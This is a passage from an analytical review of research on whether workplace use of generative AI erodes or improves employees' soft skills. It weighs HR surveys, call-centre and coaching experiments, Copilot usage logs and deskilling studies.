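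Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two tendencies together produce the illusion. People notice and hear more bad than good about others, which makes the present look bad. Their bad memories also fade faster than good ones or lose more of their emotional force, which makes the past look good. An HR department seems especially exposed to the first tendency, because it may get a complaint when colleagues can't settle an argument but no report when they can.

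To test this explanation, they asked 283 people to rate how kind, honest, nice and good others were in 2005 and in 2020, on a seven-point scale. If the explanation is right, people should see less decline among those they know personally, because they hear more good things about them. The table shows the average change participants saw.

| Comparison | People in general | People the participant knows |
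|---|---|---|
| The same individuals in 2005 and 2020 | −0.15 | +0.23 |
| Younger people in 2020 and the older people they replaced | −0.44 | −0.23 |

Participants thought that the people they knew had improved with age, but they thought less of the newcomers in their lives than of the older people who had left. The first judgment resembles one about whether experienced workers have lost skills, and the second resembles one about whether new workers failed to learn them. If HR leaders think like these participants, they will probably judge new graduates more harshly than colleagues they have known for years.

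Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, ran five studies of American adults. On average, participants said that children had become less respectful and less fond of reading since the participants were young. They didn't think that children had become less intelligent. But on all three traits, the people who scored highest were the most likely to see a decline. Well-read people, for instance, were especially likely to think that children no longer like to read.

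Protzko and Schooler think this happens partly because adults remember the children of the past as like their own present selves. To check this, they gave 1,500 people a test of how well read they were and randomly told each of them that they had scored in the top or the bottom 15%. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this changed memory slightly reduced how much decline they saw in children today. The feedback had no significant direct effect on what people thought of today's children.

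HR leaders are probably better than average at talking to others. If the pattern holds for soft skills, they would be especially quick to notice poor communication in new graduates and might remember their own generation of graduates as more tactful than it was.

### How far this applies to skills at work

Mastroianni and Gilbert studied kindness and honesty, but a kind person can still lack workplace skills such as running a meeting. Research on attitudes toward young people is a little closer to the survey's subject. Protzko and Schooler (2022), in *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, found that older adults saw more decline than younger adults did in nearly all of ten traits, including work ethic and self-sufficiency. Conflict resolution wasn't among the ten, and the participants were judging children, not employees.

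It also matters whom the HR leaders were thinking about. If they pictured colleagues they work with every day, the research predicts they would see improvement, so a report of decline would be more surprising and more believable. The illusion could apply in full if they pictured several thousand employees whom they know mostly through complaints and managers' reports. The press accounts don't make clear which group the question was about.

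The illusion may not explain everything, because most offices have used generative AI for only a few years. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that participants rated people in 2020 as significantly worse than in 2016, but not significantly worse than in 2018. Over the short time that offices have used AI, a general feeling that people are getting worse may be too weak to account for the answers of 52% of leaders, unless those leaders were comparing today's staff with those of ten years ago.

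Some declines are also real. Human Progress' *Moral Progress Is Hidden in Plain Sight*, which generally argues that people are too gloomy about morality, mentions a University of Southern California survey that found conscientiousness falling in 2025. Protzko and Schooler say they can't rule out actual declines in the traits they studied. Their research is a reason to distrust a feeling of decline, but it can't show that HR leaders' employees communicate as well as ever.

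### What HR leaders and workers can see for themselves

Defenders of the survey can point out that HR leaders at large firms see far more workers than almost anyone else. They hear about disputes in many departments, interview new staff every year and read performance reviews. An HR director who sees hundreds of graduates is less likely than a single manager to be misled by two tactless ones.

However, experience with people today doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of people in the past. Popular Science's *Kids these days only seem dumb if you think you’re a genius* describes a survey of experts on cognitive development. Most thought children hadn't become better at resisting rewards such as sweets over the past 50 years, but Protzko's research showed that they had.

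An HR leader could answer more reliably by checking old performance ratings or counting complaints, although these can also mislead. Complaints might double because employees have become worse at settling arguments, or because the company has made it easier to complain. Neither press account mentions any leader who checked such records before answering.

Workers' reports about themselves are a better reply. People tend to think that they and those around them are improving, so a worker who says AI has made her own social skills worse goes against that tendency. In GoTo's survey, 31% of employees said this. Their answers are hard to dismiss as complaints about the young, because they were describing themselves and Gen Z employees were more likely to answer this way.

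That 31% is also compatible with 52% of leaders seeing harm, because the first figure is a share of workers and the second a share of leaders. If 310 of the 1,000 employees at a firm have become worse at dealing with people, its HR director can truthfully say that AI use is degrading soft skills there. In principle, every HR leader could report harm even if most workers had suffered none.

Asking workers directly removes the risk that someone else has misjudged them, but their answers have some of the same problems as those of their HR directors. Workers may agree with whatever a survey suggests, and they have read the same articles about AI making people worse at their jobs. A worker who had an awkward meeting last week can't easily tell whether AI had anything to do with it.

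### Whether agreement between surveys adds much

Several surveys report similar results, but their agreement does not necessarily make up for the weaknesses of each. D2L's respondents, like General Assembly's, reported a decline in skills. They said recent entry-level hires were weaker in communication, interpersonal skills and problem-solving than those of several years earlier. eCampus News' *AI is reshaping entry-level work and the talent pipeline* (2026) calls these gaps "perceived".

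Agreement between surveys is good evidence when they are likely to go wrong in different ways, because their errors then tend to cancel out. These two could easily share the same errors, since both asked HR decision-makers for their impressions, both had a sponsor that sells learning products, and both sets of respondents could have been comparing today's graduates with earlier ones they remembered too favorably.

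Combining five surveys of 510 people each would reduce the margin of error from 4.3 percentage points to about 1.9. But if the surveys' shared problems added 10 points to the share of leaders who report harm, the combined result would still be 10 points too high.

Agreement between HR leaders and employees is stronger evidence than agreement between two groups of HR leaders, because most employees have no training budget to protect. But Preply, MyIQ and GoTo, whose employee surveys are the most relevant to soft skills, also have products to sell. Clients would be a more independent source. They talk to a company's staff regularly and have no stake in its training budget, and they could rate how well the staff handle a complaint without anyone mentioning AI.

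## The case that AI can improve soft skills

When a software company gave its customer support agents an AI assistant, customers began writing to the agents more politely and asked for a manager less often. Their behavior is close to an outside view of the agents' soft skills, and nobody had asked them about AI. People who think AI can improve soft skills prefer results like these to any survey of HR leaders, because the results come from how people behaved.

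They argue first that most workers get little teaching in soft skills. An account manager whose apology makes a client angrier may never learn which sentence was the problem. She could write her own apologies for ten years, as critics of AI want her to, and keep making the same mistake. AI could show her a better apology as she writes, or review her last phone call and point out where the client lost patience. It could also play the angry client, so that she can make her worst mistakes without upsetting a real one.

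Supporters of this view only need to show that AI can teach people to deal with others, and that people keep what they learn when they stop using AI. They can accept that some people who have AI write their messages learn nothing.

### Suggested replies in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and helped small business owners in the US. Their AI assistant ran on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. The assistant's developers had trained it further on customer service chats, giving extra weight to those of top agents and favouring replies that expressed empathy. During a chat, it suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore.

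The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. With AI, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. New agents with AI did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

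Much of that gain probably came from technical knowledge, such as where to find a payroll setting. The evidence on soft skills comes from the customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). After agents got AI, the average score rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). Before AI, customers asked for a manager in about 6% of chats, and that share fell by almost a quarter. But in surveys after the chats, customers were no more likely to recommend the agent than before.

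The agent and the AI produced these improvements together, so the friendlier tone can't show that the agent has become more tactful.

The best agents also did slightly worse with AI, resolving a smaller share of problems and getting lower satisfaction scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI's suggestions may have distracted these agents or tempted them to take the easier option. Even so, the agents increasingly followed the suggestions over the months. An employer with many experienced staff might gain little from such a tool and lose some quality.

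### When the AI system went down

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, which let the researchers test how agents performed without it.

During outages, agents' chats were about 15% to 25% shorter than before they got the AI assistant, which suggests they had not come to depend on it. Agents who had used AI for only a month were not much faster during an outage than before they got it, but after three months they clearly were. Those who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved a lot, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement when the system was down.

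This result suggests that people can learn from sending AI-written messages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying phrases they wouldn't have used themselves, such as a more enthusiastic greeting or a summary of the problem so far, and seeing how customers reacted.

But the researchers measured performance during outages by chat length, because they didn't know which chats had ended in a solution. An agent can finish sooner because she understands the customer better, knows more about the software, or is curt. Outages were also rare, which makes the estimates imprecise, and customers may have had different problems on those days. Agents chose whether to follow the suggestions, and those who did may have been more eager to learn anyway. The outages are good evidence that agents kept some of their speed without AI, but they don't show whether customers would have stayed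 as friendly.

### Learning from an AI rewrite

A better test would randomly assign people to use AI and then take it away. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that did this with cover letters.

In the first, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to read. One group then practised on a badly written cover letter, using an AI tool that rewrote it instantly. Another group practised alone, and a third skipped the practice. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI, on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

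The people who had practised with AI wrote the best letters. They scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, so the average person in the AI group did better than roughly 65% of the other group. They had made only about a quarter as many keystrokes while practising. When the researchers held another test the next day, 87% of participants came back, and the AI group's lead was as large as before.

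A day later, the people who had practised alone wrote no better than those who hadn't practised at all. The argument from lost practice assumes that people learn by working through a difficult message themselves, but this group apparently learned almost nothing that way. However, they had practised for only about four minutes and received no replies to their letters, whereas the account manager at least finds out whether her client is still angry.

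In the second experiment, Lira and colleagues compared AI with 49 professional editors who had an average of 25 years' experience. The editors gave people both comments and a rewritten letter. People who had used AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the later test than those who had worked with an editor. In the third experiment, some people did no practice and only read a letter that AI had rewritten. They improved as much as those who had used the AI tool, so the improvement seems to have come from seeing the example.

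The scores came from GPT-4o, which rated each letter on the same five principles that the AI tool applied. This favours anyone who picked up the tool's style. The researchers also showed pairs of letters to people who didn't know how the writers had practised, and asked whom they would rather interview. By this measure, the AI group beat the group that practised alone by 54% to 50% and tied with the people who had worked with editors.

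When Lira and colleagues described the first experiment to 150 adults, 65% wrongly predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI. HR leaders might well share that intuition, which gives the sceptics another reason to doubt General Assembly's 52%.

### Feedback on real conversations

AI can also help a human trainer see what a worker does wrong. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues studied this in the call centre of a large European financial company. IZA, a labour economics institute, published their paper, *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, in October 2025.

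Agents there had a one-to-one session with a trainer every two weeks on average. Trainers used to prepare by picking three of the agent's recent calls, but both sides complained that these were unrepresentative and sometimes argued about them. In 2023 the company gave trainers an AI tool that analysed every call. It labelled the topics discussed and the agent's good and bad habits, and measured how long the customer waited on hold. The tool sorted calls into categories the company had defined and, unlike ChatGPT, did not generate text. Agents never used the tool themselves and learned of its findings only what their trainer chose to pass on.

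Two teams got the new training in May and two more in July. Fouarge and colleagues compared the agents on these teams with agents who hadn't had the training yet or never took part. The data cover 147 agents and more than 180,000 calls. Average handling time fell by about 10%, or roughly a minute per call. It fell by 17% among agents in their first few months and by 7% among the others.

The researchers also measured communication style by counting speech habits that the company discourages. Among longer-serving agents, the share of calls with filler words such as "um" fell by about five percentage points, the share with hedges such as "maybe" by about four, and the share with shortened words such as "sec" by three. These changes seem to account for more than half of the speaking time those agents saved.

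This study is much better than the customer support study for judging whether people keep a skill without AI, because its agents spoke to customers without AI help. The trainer also stayed, so nobody had to give up a conversation with a colleague to get the feedback.

However, the company hadn't assigned the five teams at random, although it said it had no particular purpose in choosing the order. Saying "um" less often is also only a small part of communicating well. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, but the result was on the edge of statistical significance, and customers rated only 7% of calls. Most of the rise came from newer agents, whose style hadn't measurably changed, so their customers may just have been glad to spend less time on hold.

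### Rehearsing with AI

AI role-play addresses the skills in General Assembly's 52% finding most directly, because it lets people practise handling conflict. Actors and expert trainers can also provide this practice, but they are expensive. According to *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026), researchers hope that AI can offer trainee counsellors standardised, risk-free practice.

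Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built *Rehearsal*, a system in which GPT-4 plays the other person in a dispute, such as an unhappy customer. The system gives feedback on each message the user writes and shows how the other person might have reacted to a different one. The feedback follows a theory of conflict that distinguishes appeals to interests, rights and power. A shop assistant appeals to interests by asking why the customer is upset, to rights by citing the returns policy, and to power by threatening to throw the customer out. According to the theory, appeals to rights or power tend to make conflicts worse.

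Forty people watched a four-minute video on these strategies and could read a summary. Half of them then practised with the AI. Afterwards everyone argued by text chat, without help, with a researcher who didn't know who had practised. The table shows how often, on average, each group used the main strategies.

| Strategy in the unaided argument | Video and AI practice | Video only |
|---|---|---|
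| Appealing to interests | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Making a proposal | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Using threats or coercion | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Appealing to rights | about 0 | 0.5 |

The two groups didn't differ significantly on a quiz about the strategies, so practice seems to have helped people use what they knew. One person who had only watched the video wrote that such strategies are easy to read about but "a lot harder to implement and stick to".

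This is a real improvement in handling conflict with another person, but the comparison favored AI. The other group had no practice, so a colleague playing the customer might have worked just as well. The researcher in the final argument also followed rules that rewarded the strategies in the video, giving way when people kept cooperating, which some real customers don't do. The argument took place straight after the training, so Shaikh and colleagues couldn't tell how long the improvement would last.

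*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, on empathy. Each of the 968 participants had three four-minute text conversations in which they comforted an AI partner about a problem such as losing a job or being passed over for promotion. Between conversations, one group got personal feedback from an AI coach, another watched two videos of a human coach (92 seconds in total), a third got both, and a control group got neither.

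Another AI model scored the conversations, with higher scores for acknowledging feelings or asking to hear more and lower scores for giving unwanted advice. AI coaching raised the overall score by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55, and the two together by 1.26. Human raters mostly preferred the conversations that the AI scored higher. Coached people rarely copied whole phrases from the coach's suggestions, and their messages didn't start to sound more like AI.

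The effect was less widespread than these averages suggest. Only 22% of the people with an AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9% of those who watched the videos and 3% of the control group. A minute and a half of video produced more than half of the average gain from AI coaching. Everyone practised and took the test with AI partners in the same session, so the trial can't show that a grieving colleague would feel better understood.

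Kumar and colleagues also found that people were very poor judges of their own empathy. While 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding quite a bit or very much, the AI scorer agreed in only 9% of cases, and participants' self-ratings were almost unrelated to their scores. This weakens the employee surveys too, because if people can't tell how well they have just comforted someone, workers who say AI has worsened their social skills may also be misjudging themselves.

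### Results from clinics and negotiations

Doctors and therapists have long used role-play, and AI versions are spreading. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) describes SOPHIE 2.0, in which clinicians talk to an AI patient and get feedback. An earlier version improved conversations about serious illness in a randomised trial. The 59 clinicians and students who tried the new version scored higher in their second conversation than in their first, but there was no control group, so they may only have been getting used to the system.

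In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), graduate students of psychotherapy used AI feedback on their role-plays in a two-term course. They debated whether their own responses had been better than the AI's suggestions. That takes some prior training, and a new graduate in an office may not know enough to disagree.

The results for negotiation are less encouraging. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT, an ordinary handbook and an AI coach that the researchers had built, in an experiment with 267 people. Participants liked being able to rehearse with AI, but they often found its advice wordy and scattered, and some felt overwhelmed. The researchers concluded that AI isn't automatically better than a well-organised text.

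*Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment on negotiations between several parties, with AI acting as an advisor, coach or delegate. Access to a coach did not significantly change the outcome. Delegates produced the largest estimated gain, though it wasn't statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of AI at once. If that gain is real, it presents a problem for employers, because the AI that helps most in a negotiation may be the one the employee learns least from.

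### How long the gains lasted

The studies differ in whether people had AI when the researchers measured them, and in how long ago they had last received help.

| Study | Help from AI | AI available when measured? | Time since the last help | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, normal days | Suggested replies | Yes | None | Customers' tone, requests for a manager, speed |
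| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, outages | Suggested replies | No | Minutes to hours | Speed |
| Lira and colleagues | A rewritten letter | No | Up to one day | Quality of cover letters |
| Fouarge and colleagues | Call data for trainers | No | Days or weeks between sessions | Speed, some speaking habits |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Role-play with feedback | No | Same session | Strategies in a conflict |
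| Kumar and colleagues | Feedback from a coach | Only as the conversation partner | Same session | Expressed empathy |

The call centre gains lasted for the few months that Fouarge and colleagues observed, but the sessions continued throughout. An agent who says "um" less often while a trainer reviews her calls every two weeks might return to her old habit once the reviews stop. None of these researchers ended the help and then tested people a month later.

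The two strongest results on dealing with people, one on conflict and one on empathy, are among those with the shortest follow-up. Someone who has just spent 25 minutes learning not to make threats will probably avoid them in the next conversation, but she may not remember the lesson months later when a colleague takes credit for her work.

### Assistants that write the message for you

One could dismiss all this evidence because it concerns special tools, such as conflict simulators, that few office workers use. Office workers more often ask an ordinary assistant to write their emails, and General Assembly's respondents were judging the effects of AI use in general.

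People can learn from a message that AI writes for them. The customer support assistant suggested whole replies, and Lira's tool returned a finished letter. In Lira's third experiment, people learned from the letter without having to edit it.

Workers do have to read the AI's version to learn from it, though. Lira's participants had just had a lesson on what makes writing good, over 90% of them wanted to improve at least somewhat, and they had nothing else to do. The support agents also had a reason to pay attention, since customers answered within moments and the agents had to deal with the reply. But a worker with thirty emails to clear before lunch may send the AI's version without checking it.

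With repeated use, the lost practice may also come to outweigh the benefit of seeing good examples. The first AI-written apology could show the account manager that she shouldn't blame the courier. By the hundredth, she has probably learned what the examples can teach her, but she is still missing out on practice. Lira and colleagues tested a single use of AI and say that repeated use might bring smaller benefits, or even harm.

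They also suspect that examples work unusually well for writing, because a good letter displays the principles behind it, whereas the answer to a maths problem can hide the steps. This difference may help explain why, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), studies in various fields have found that people do worse on unaided tests after practising with unrestricted AI help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that people who did more of the reasoning on logic puzzles themselves gained more. Similarly, Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI, but only the one who uses it alongside practice builds the skill.

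An AI-written example can teach only part of how to deal with people. An account manager who reads an AI-written apology to a client can see which words to use, but not why to admit the mistake before explaining the delay. She also can't learn from it that she should have phoned the client instead.

She could ask her ordinary assistant to play the client and rehearse the call. But when Shaikh and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to act out a conflict, it became agreeable too quickly, offering solutions even when the user had not tried to resolve anything. They needed a special sequence of prompts to make it keep up the conflict for a realistic time. Newer models may give in less easily, but anyone who practises with a partner that gives in to everything could come away believing that their usual approach works.

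## Whether AI use reduces contact between colleagues

Rehearsing with AI matters less if workers still have plenty of real conversations to learn from. The argument that workers are losing practice assumes that they have fewer of these conversations because AI now does things they used to need each other for. The MyIQ and Adaptavist surveys found that many workers believe this is happening. A few researchers have tested it by logging what workers did or by randomly giving AI to some of them. Their results suggest that workers mostly still meet and email as much as before, but increasingly take quick questions and early ideas to AI.

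### Meetings and email

The largest experiment comes from Microsoft. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the email, meeting and document programs they already used. For six months, software logs recorded how long both groups spent on email and in video meetings, but not what they wrote or said.

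Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Those who then used Copilot in more than half of the weeks cut this by 3.6 hours, or 31%. But they replied to about as many email conversations as they would have without it (13.8 a week instead of 14.1), and about as quickly.

Time in meetings didn't fall either. It had averaged 5.2 hours a week, and the estimated effect of regular Copilot use is a rise of 11 minutes. The margin of error runs from about 2 minutes less to 24 minutes more, so a large average fall is very unlikely. However, the hours that Copilot saved don't seem to have gone into extra meetings.

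These results count against the simplest version of the argument, that people with AI stop dealing with each other. They are less reassuring about how much effort workers put into each exchange. If a worker sends the same number of replies in two-thirds of the time, the logs can't show whether AI is choosing some of her words or just summarising long email chains for her. Summarising wouldn't reduce her practice in writing to people.

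Results also varied between firms, which the averages don't show. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same experiment, found that meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at as many others. AI summaries might let people skip meetings at some firms and encourage them to discuss more things live at others.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that a typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. One person can speed up her own email, but she can't shorten a meeting unless the others agree. Dillon and colleagues think this may be why email changed and meetings didn't. They found no clear difference between workers who had more colleagues with Copilot and those who had fewer, but even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. The effect on meetings could be quite different in an office where everyone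 has used a much better AI for two years. The logs also didn't record conversations at a desk or in a corridor.

Newer figures seem to show contact rising. ActivTrak sells software that monitors what employees do on their computers. Its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) compares the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Their time on email rose by 104% and their time on chat and messaging by 145%. ActivTrak also reports a 34% rise in collaboration across all the employees it monitors.

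These numbers are hard to take literally. According to Fortune (2026), time spent on every kind of work rose by at least 27%, which would normally require a much longer day. Yet the average working day in ActivTrak's full data got nine minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025. The 10,584 people may have been unusual, or the categories may cover only part of what they do. ActivTrak also mentions no comparison group, and people may start using AI when they take on a bigger job that brings more email anyway. The Microsoft experiment, which found that email time fell, deserves more weight because it had a comparison group. Still, neither set of logs shows people with AI withdrawing from their colleagues.

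### Questions that used to go to a colleague

A question asked across a desk takes two minutes and leaves no record, so such questions could disappear without changing any of these figures. Anthropic gathered more direct evidence about them in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said they now ask far more questions than before, but send 80% to 90% of them to Claude. If all of that person's questions used to go to colleagues, they would have to ask five to ten times as many in total for colleagues to get as many as before.

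Another employee said Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but called the last 20% "crucial" and still went to teammates for it. That may be an improvement for an experienced engineer, who gets fewer interruptions and more substantial conversations, but it could be worse for a newcomer. Most of a newcomer's questions are easy, and asking them is how newcomers get to know the people they will later need for help with the hard ones.

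About half of the staff said their team's collaboration hadn't changed. The senior engineer who missed hearing from junior colleagues also thought they now got better answers and learned faster, though presumably about code rather than about people. The answers weren't anonymous, and the company interviewed the first 53 people to respond, who may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. Anthropic's staff also use AI far more than most office workers do, so their experience may show what will happen elsewhere, but it can't show how common reduced contact is now.

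In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 knowledge workers to read short descriptions of work situations that varied in whether and how the worker used AI. For each one, participants rated how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help afterwards. Across 2,444 ratings, they said they were less likely to ask after working with AI, especially on brainstorming tasks. The effect was stronger for people without management duties than for managers.

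People were more willing to ask a colleague when they used AI in a shared workspace visible to their team. An employer could try this cheaply by having a team ask AI its questions in a common channel, where a colleague might see one and answer it. But Chow and colleagues warn that making all AI use visible has drawbacks. Other studies they cite found that workers think less of colleagues who admit to using AI.

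The researchers varied the situations themselves, so they have good evidence that AI changed what people said they would do, but what people actually do may be different. Someone who says she wouldn't bother a colleague may well do so an hour before a deadline. Chow and colleagues also describe earlier research in which employees who often used AI were lonelier but gave their colleagues more help, apparently because they wanted company. If that is common, people who stop asking for help could regain some of the lost contact by offering it.

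### When AI takes a teammate's place

Brainstorming is also where employers have the clearest reason to use AI in place of contact between colleagues. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G), new products usually begin with a very small team from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) studied 776 P&G professionals to test whether AI could do the job of one of these team members. The 2026 journal version counts 791 because it includes 15 who didn't complete the surveys.

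In a one-day online workshop held between May and July 2024, participants developed an idea for a real problem in their business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had worked in a pair or used the tool then rated the proposals. Participants rated their feelings before and after the task.

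The table shows quality and feelings in standard deviations above or below the result for people who worked alone without AI.

| Arrangement | Quality | Proposals in the top tenth | Change in positive feelings | Change in negative feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone without AI | 0 | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | 10% | +0.27 | +0.14 |
| Alone with AI | +0.37 | 8% | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15% | +0.64 | −0.24 |

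People working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. In a day, two employees can produce one proposal as a pair, or two proposals about as good on average if they work separately with AI. A manager who cares about average quality therefore has little reason to pair them up. P&G's executives had already complained that it was hard to find a time when both departments could meet.

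Pairs with AI seem to have an advantage at the top, since 15% of their proposals were among the best tenth, compared with 8% for individuals with AI. But a pair uses up two people's time. If two people each have a 7.7% chance of a top proposal (the unrounded figure) and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.077)² ≈ 0.15

So two separate employees with AI would produce a top proposal about as often as a pair with AI, but the firm would then have to recognise which of their two proposals was better. Participants in the experiment first came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for people with AI, whether alone or in pairs. One explanation in *The Cybernetic Teammate* is that AI tends to approve of ideas that a human teammate would question. If so, employees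 who work alone with AI miss out on disagreements that improve their choices and give them practice in handling conflict.

When working alone without AI, R&D staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, so an employee may have less need to consult the other department. But AI may have made cooperation within pairs more equal. Pairs without AI tended to produce either a technical or a commercial proposal, probably because one partner dominated, while pairs with AI more often combined the two. A quiet employee might get more practice at contributing in a more equal pair.

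Positive feelings rose most among participants who worked in pairs with AI, which is another reason to keep teams. However, people who worked alone with AI felt at least as good as pairs without it, so employees might not object much if their firm stopped pairing them. Participants were reacting to a single day with a new tool, and most of those in pairs barely knew their partner, so working alone for six months could feel very different.

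Dell'Acqua and colleagues decided who worked alone, so their experiment can't show whether contact at P&G fell once its staff had AI. It does show that a firm could save money by reducing contact and might not notice any harm for some time.

### Talking to an AI partner

People who work with AI in place of a colleague may write more messages than before. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recruited 2,234 people in the US to create online ads for a think tank. Each had 40 minutes to work with either another participant or an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o and could chat, edit text and choose images. The researchers didn't reveal who had an AI partner until afterwards, but about 95% of those who had one guessed correctly.

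People with an AI partner sent 62% more messages than people with a human partner, about 33 each instead of 20. A smaller share of their messages was social or emotional (47% instead of 58%), and a larger share was about the task (45% instead of 36%). Ju and Aral report "18% fewer interpersonal messages", but the 18% is the drop in these messages' share of the total. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of 16 social or emotional messages per person to an AI partner and 12 to a human one, which suggests that people sent more of them to AI.

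People made none of those remarks to a colleague, and they probably learned less from them about dealing with one. AI doesn't need encouragement or take offence at a blunt request. In the researchers' examples, human partners apologised for a delay, or disagreed about whether blue or green would look better and agreed to try both. People with an AI partner were more likely to give an instruction, such as asking for a picture of a professional at a desk. They also left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs.

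In human pairs, people who devoted more of their messages to social matters produced more ads. With an AI partner, that link disappeared, and people who sent a larger share of social messages tended to produce worse text. Someone who works mainly with AI could therefore get used to skipping the friendly remarks that help when working with people. Ju and Aral didn't test whether anyone carried this habit into a later conversation with a person.

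As at P&G, an employer could easily prefer the AI partner, because people who had one produced 50% more ads each. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media site X, those from human-AI teams and all-human teams performed about equally well overall. But the participants were strangers who would not keep working together, so they had less reason to build a relationship than people who share an office. The experiment also had no group working alone, so it can't show how much the AI partner added compared with working alone.

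### An attempt to keep colleagues talking

A firm could instead require its staff to talk to each other while they use AI. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tried this with 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc., in 194 pairs. Everyone had Copilot, and each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to follow a procedure called "Create-Out-Loud", in which they met by video, talked the plan through, and then had Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

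Only 71 of the 97 pairs who had to follow the procedure produced a plan, compared with 93 of the 97 other pairs. Their plans also scored lower, with an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the other pairs.

Some of that gap may be unrelated to talking. All the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon, and all the others worked in the morning. The AI model that graded the plans also tended to give longer ones higher scores, and the pairs with the procedure wrote less (454 words on average, compared with 740). Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3.

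Many participants never had the assigned conversation. Of the 165 people assigned to the procedure whose survey answers showed what they had done, 77 couldn't meet their partner, 51 met but used Copilot separately, and only 37 met and used it together. The pairs who did everything as planned still averaged 12.5, compared with 17.2 for the free-working pairs who answered the same survey questions. But there were only 22 such pairs, and the researchers hadn't chosen at random which pairs followed the instructions.

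The result reflects this procedure more than conversation in general, because talking used up part of the half hour and Copilot had to draft the plan from a transcript without knowing much about the company. Farach and colleagues also didn't test anyone's soft skills. An employee who spends 20 minutes persuading a colleague may end up with a worse plan but become slightly better at persuading people. Her firm would see the worse plan that afternoon, while any benefit to her skills might take months to show, so the firm could easily drop a practice worth keeping.

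### Why less contact may not mean less skill

If AI mainly replaces quick questions and shared brainstorming, its effect on soft skills depends on what people were practising in those exchanges. A log of contacts between colleagues would not show this, because it would count each lost exchange equally. An account manager who asks AI rather than a colleague where to find the refund form loses a few seconds of small talk. If she uses AI rather than a colleague to work out how to win back an angry client, she loses a chance to defend her view, hear why it is wrong and give way politely.

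None of these researchers counted how many disagreements people had at work before and after they got AI. Disagreements could have become rarer even where total contact did not fall, or more common, for instance if colleagues argued about who was responsible for a mistake AI made.

To find out whether contact and skill are related, researchers would have to record how often the same workers dealt with each other over many months and then test how well they dealt with each other without AI. The Microsoft experiment recorded emails and meetings for long enough but didn't test anyone's skills.

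## Whether people do worse without AI after relying on it

Researchers in other fields have let people work with AI, then taken it away and measured how well they performed without it, which the office studies did not do. Several found that people performed worse afterwards. But the researchers mostly tested programmers, doctors and people solving puzzles, and a low score may mean that someone lost an ability, never learned it or stopped trying.

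### Learning something new with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two short tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. This is a large difference, about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. On average, using AI didn't save a significant amount of time.

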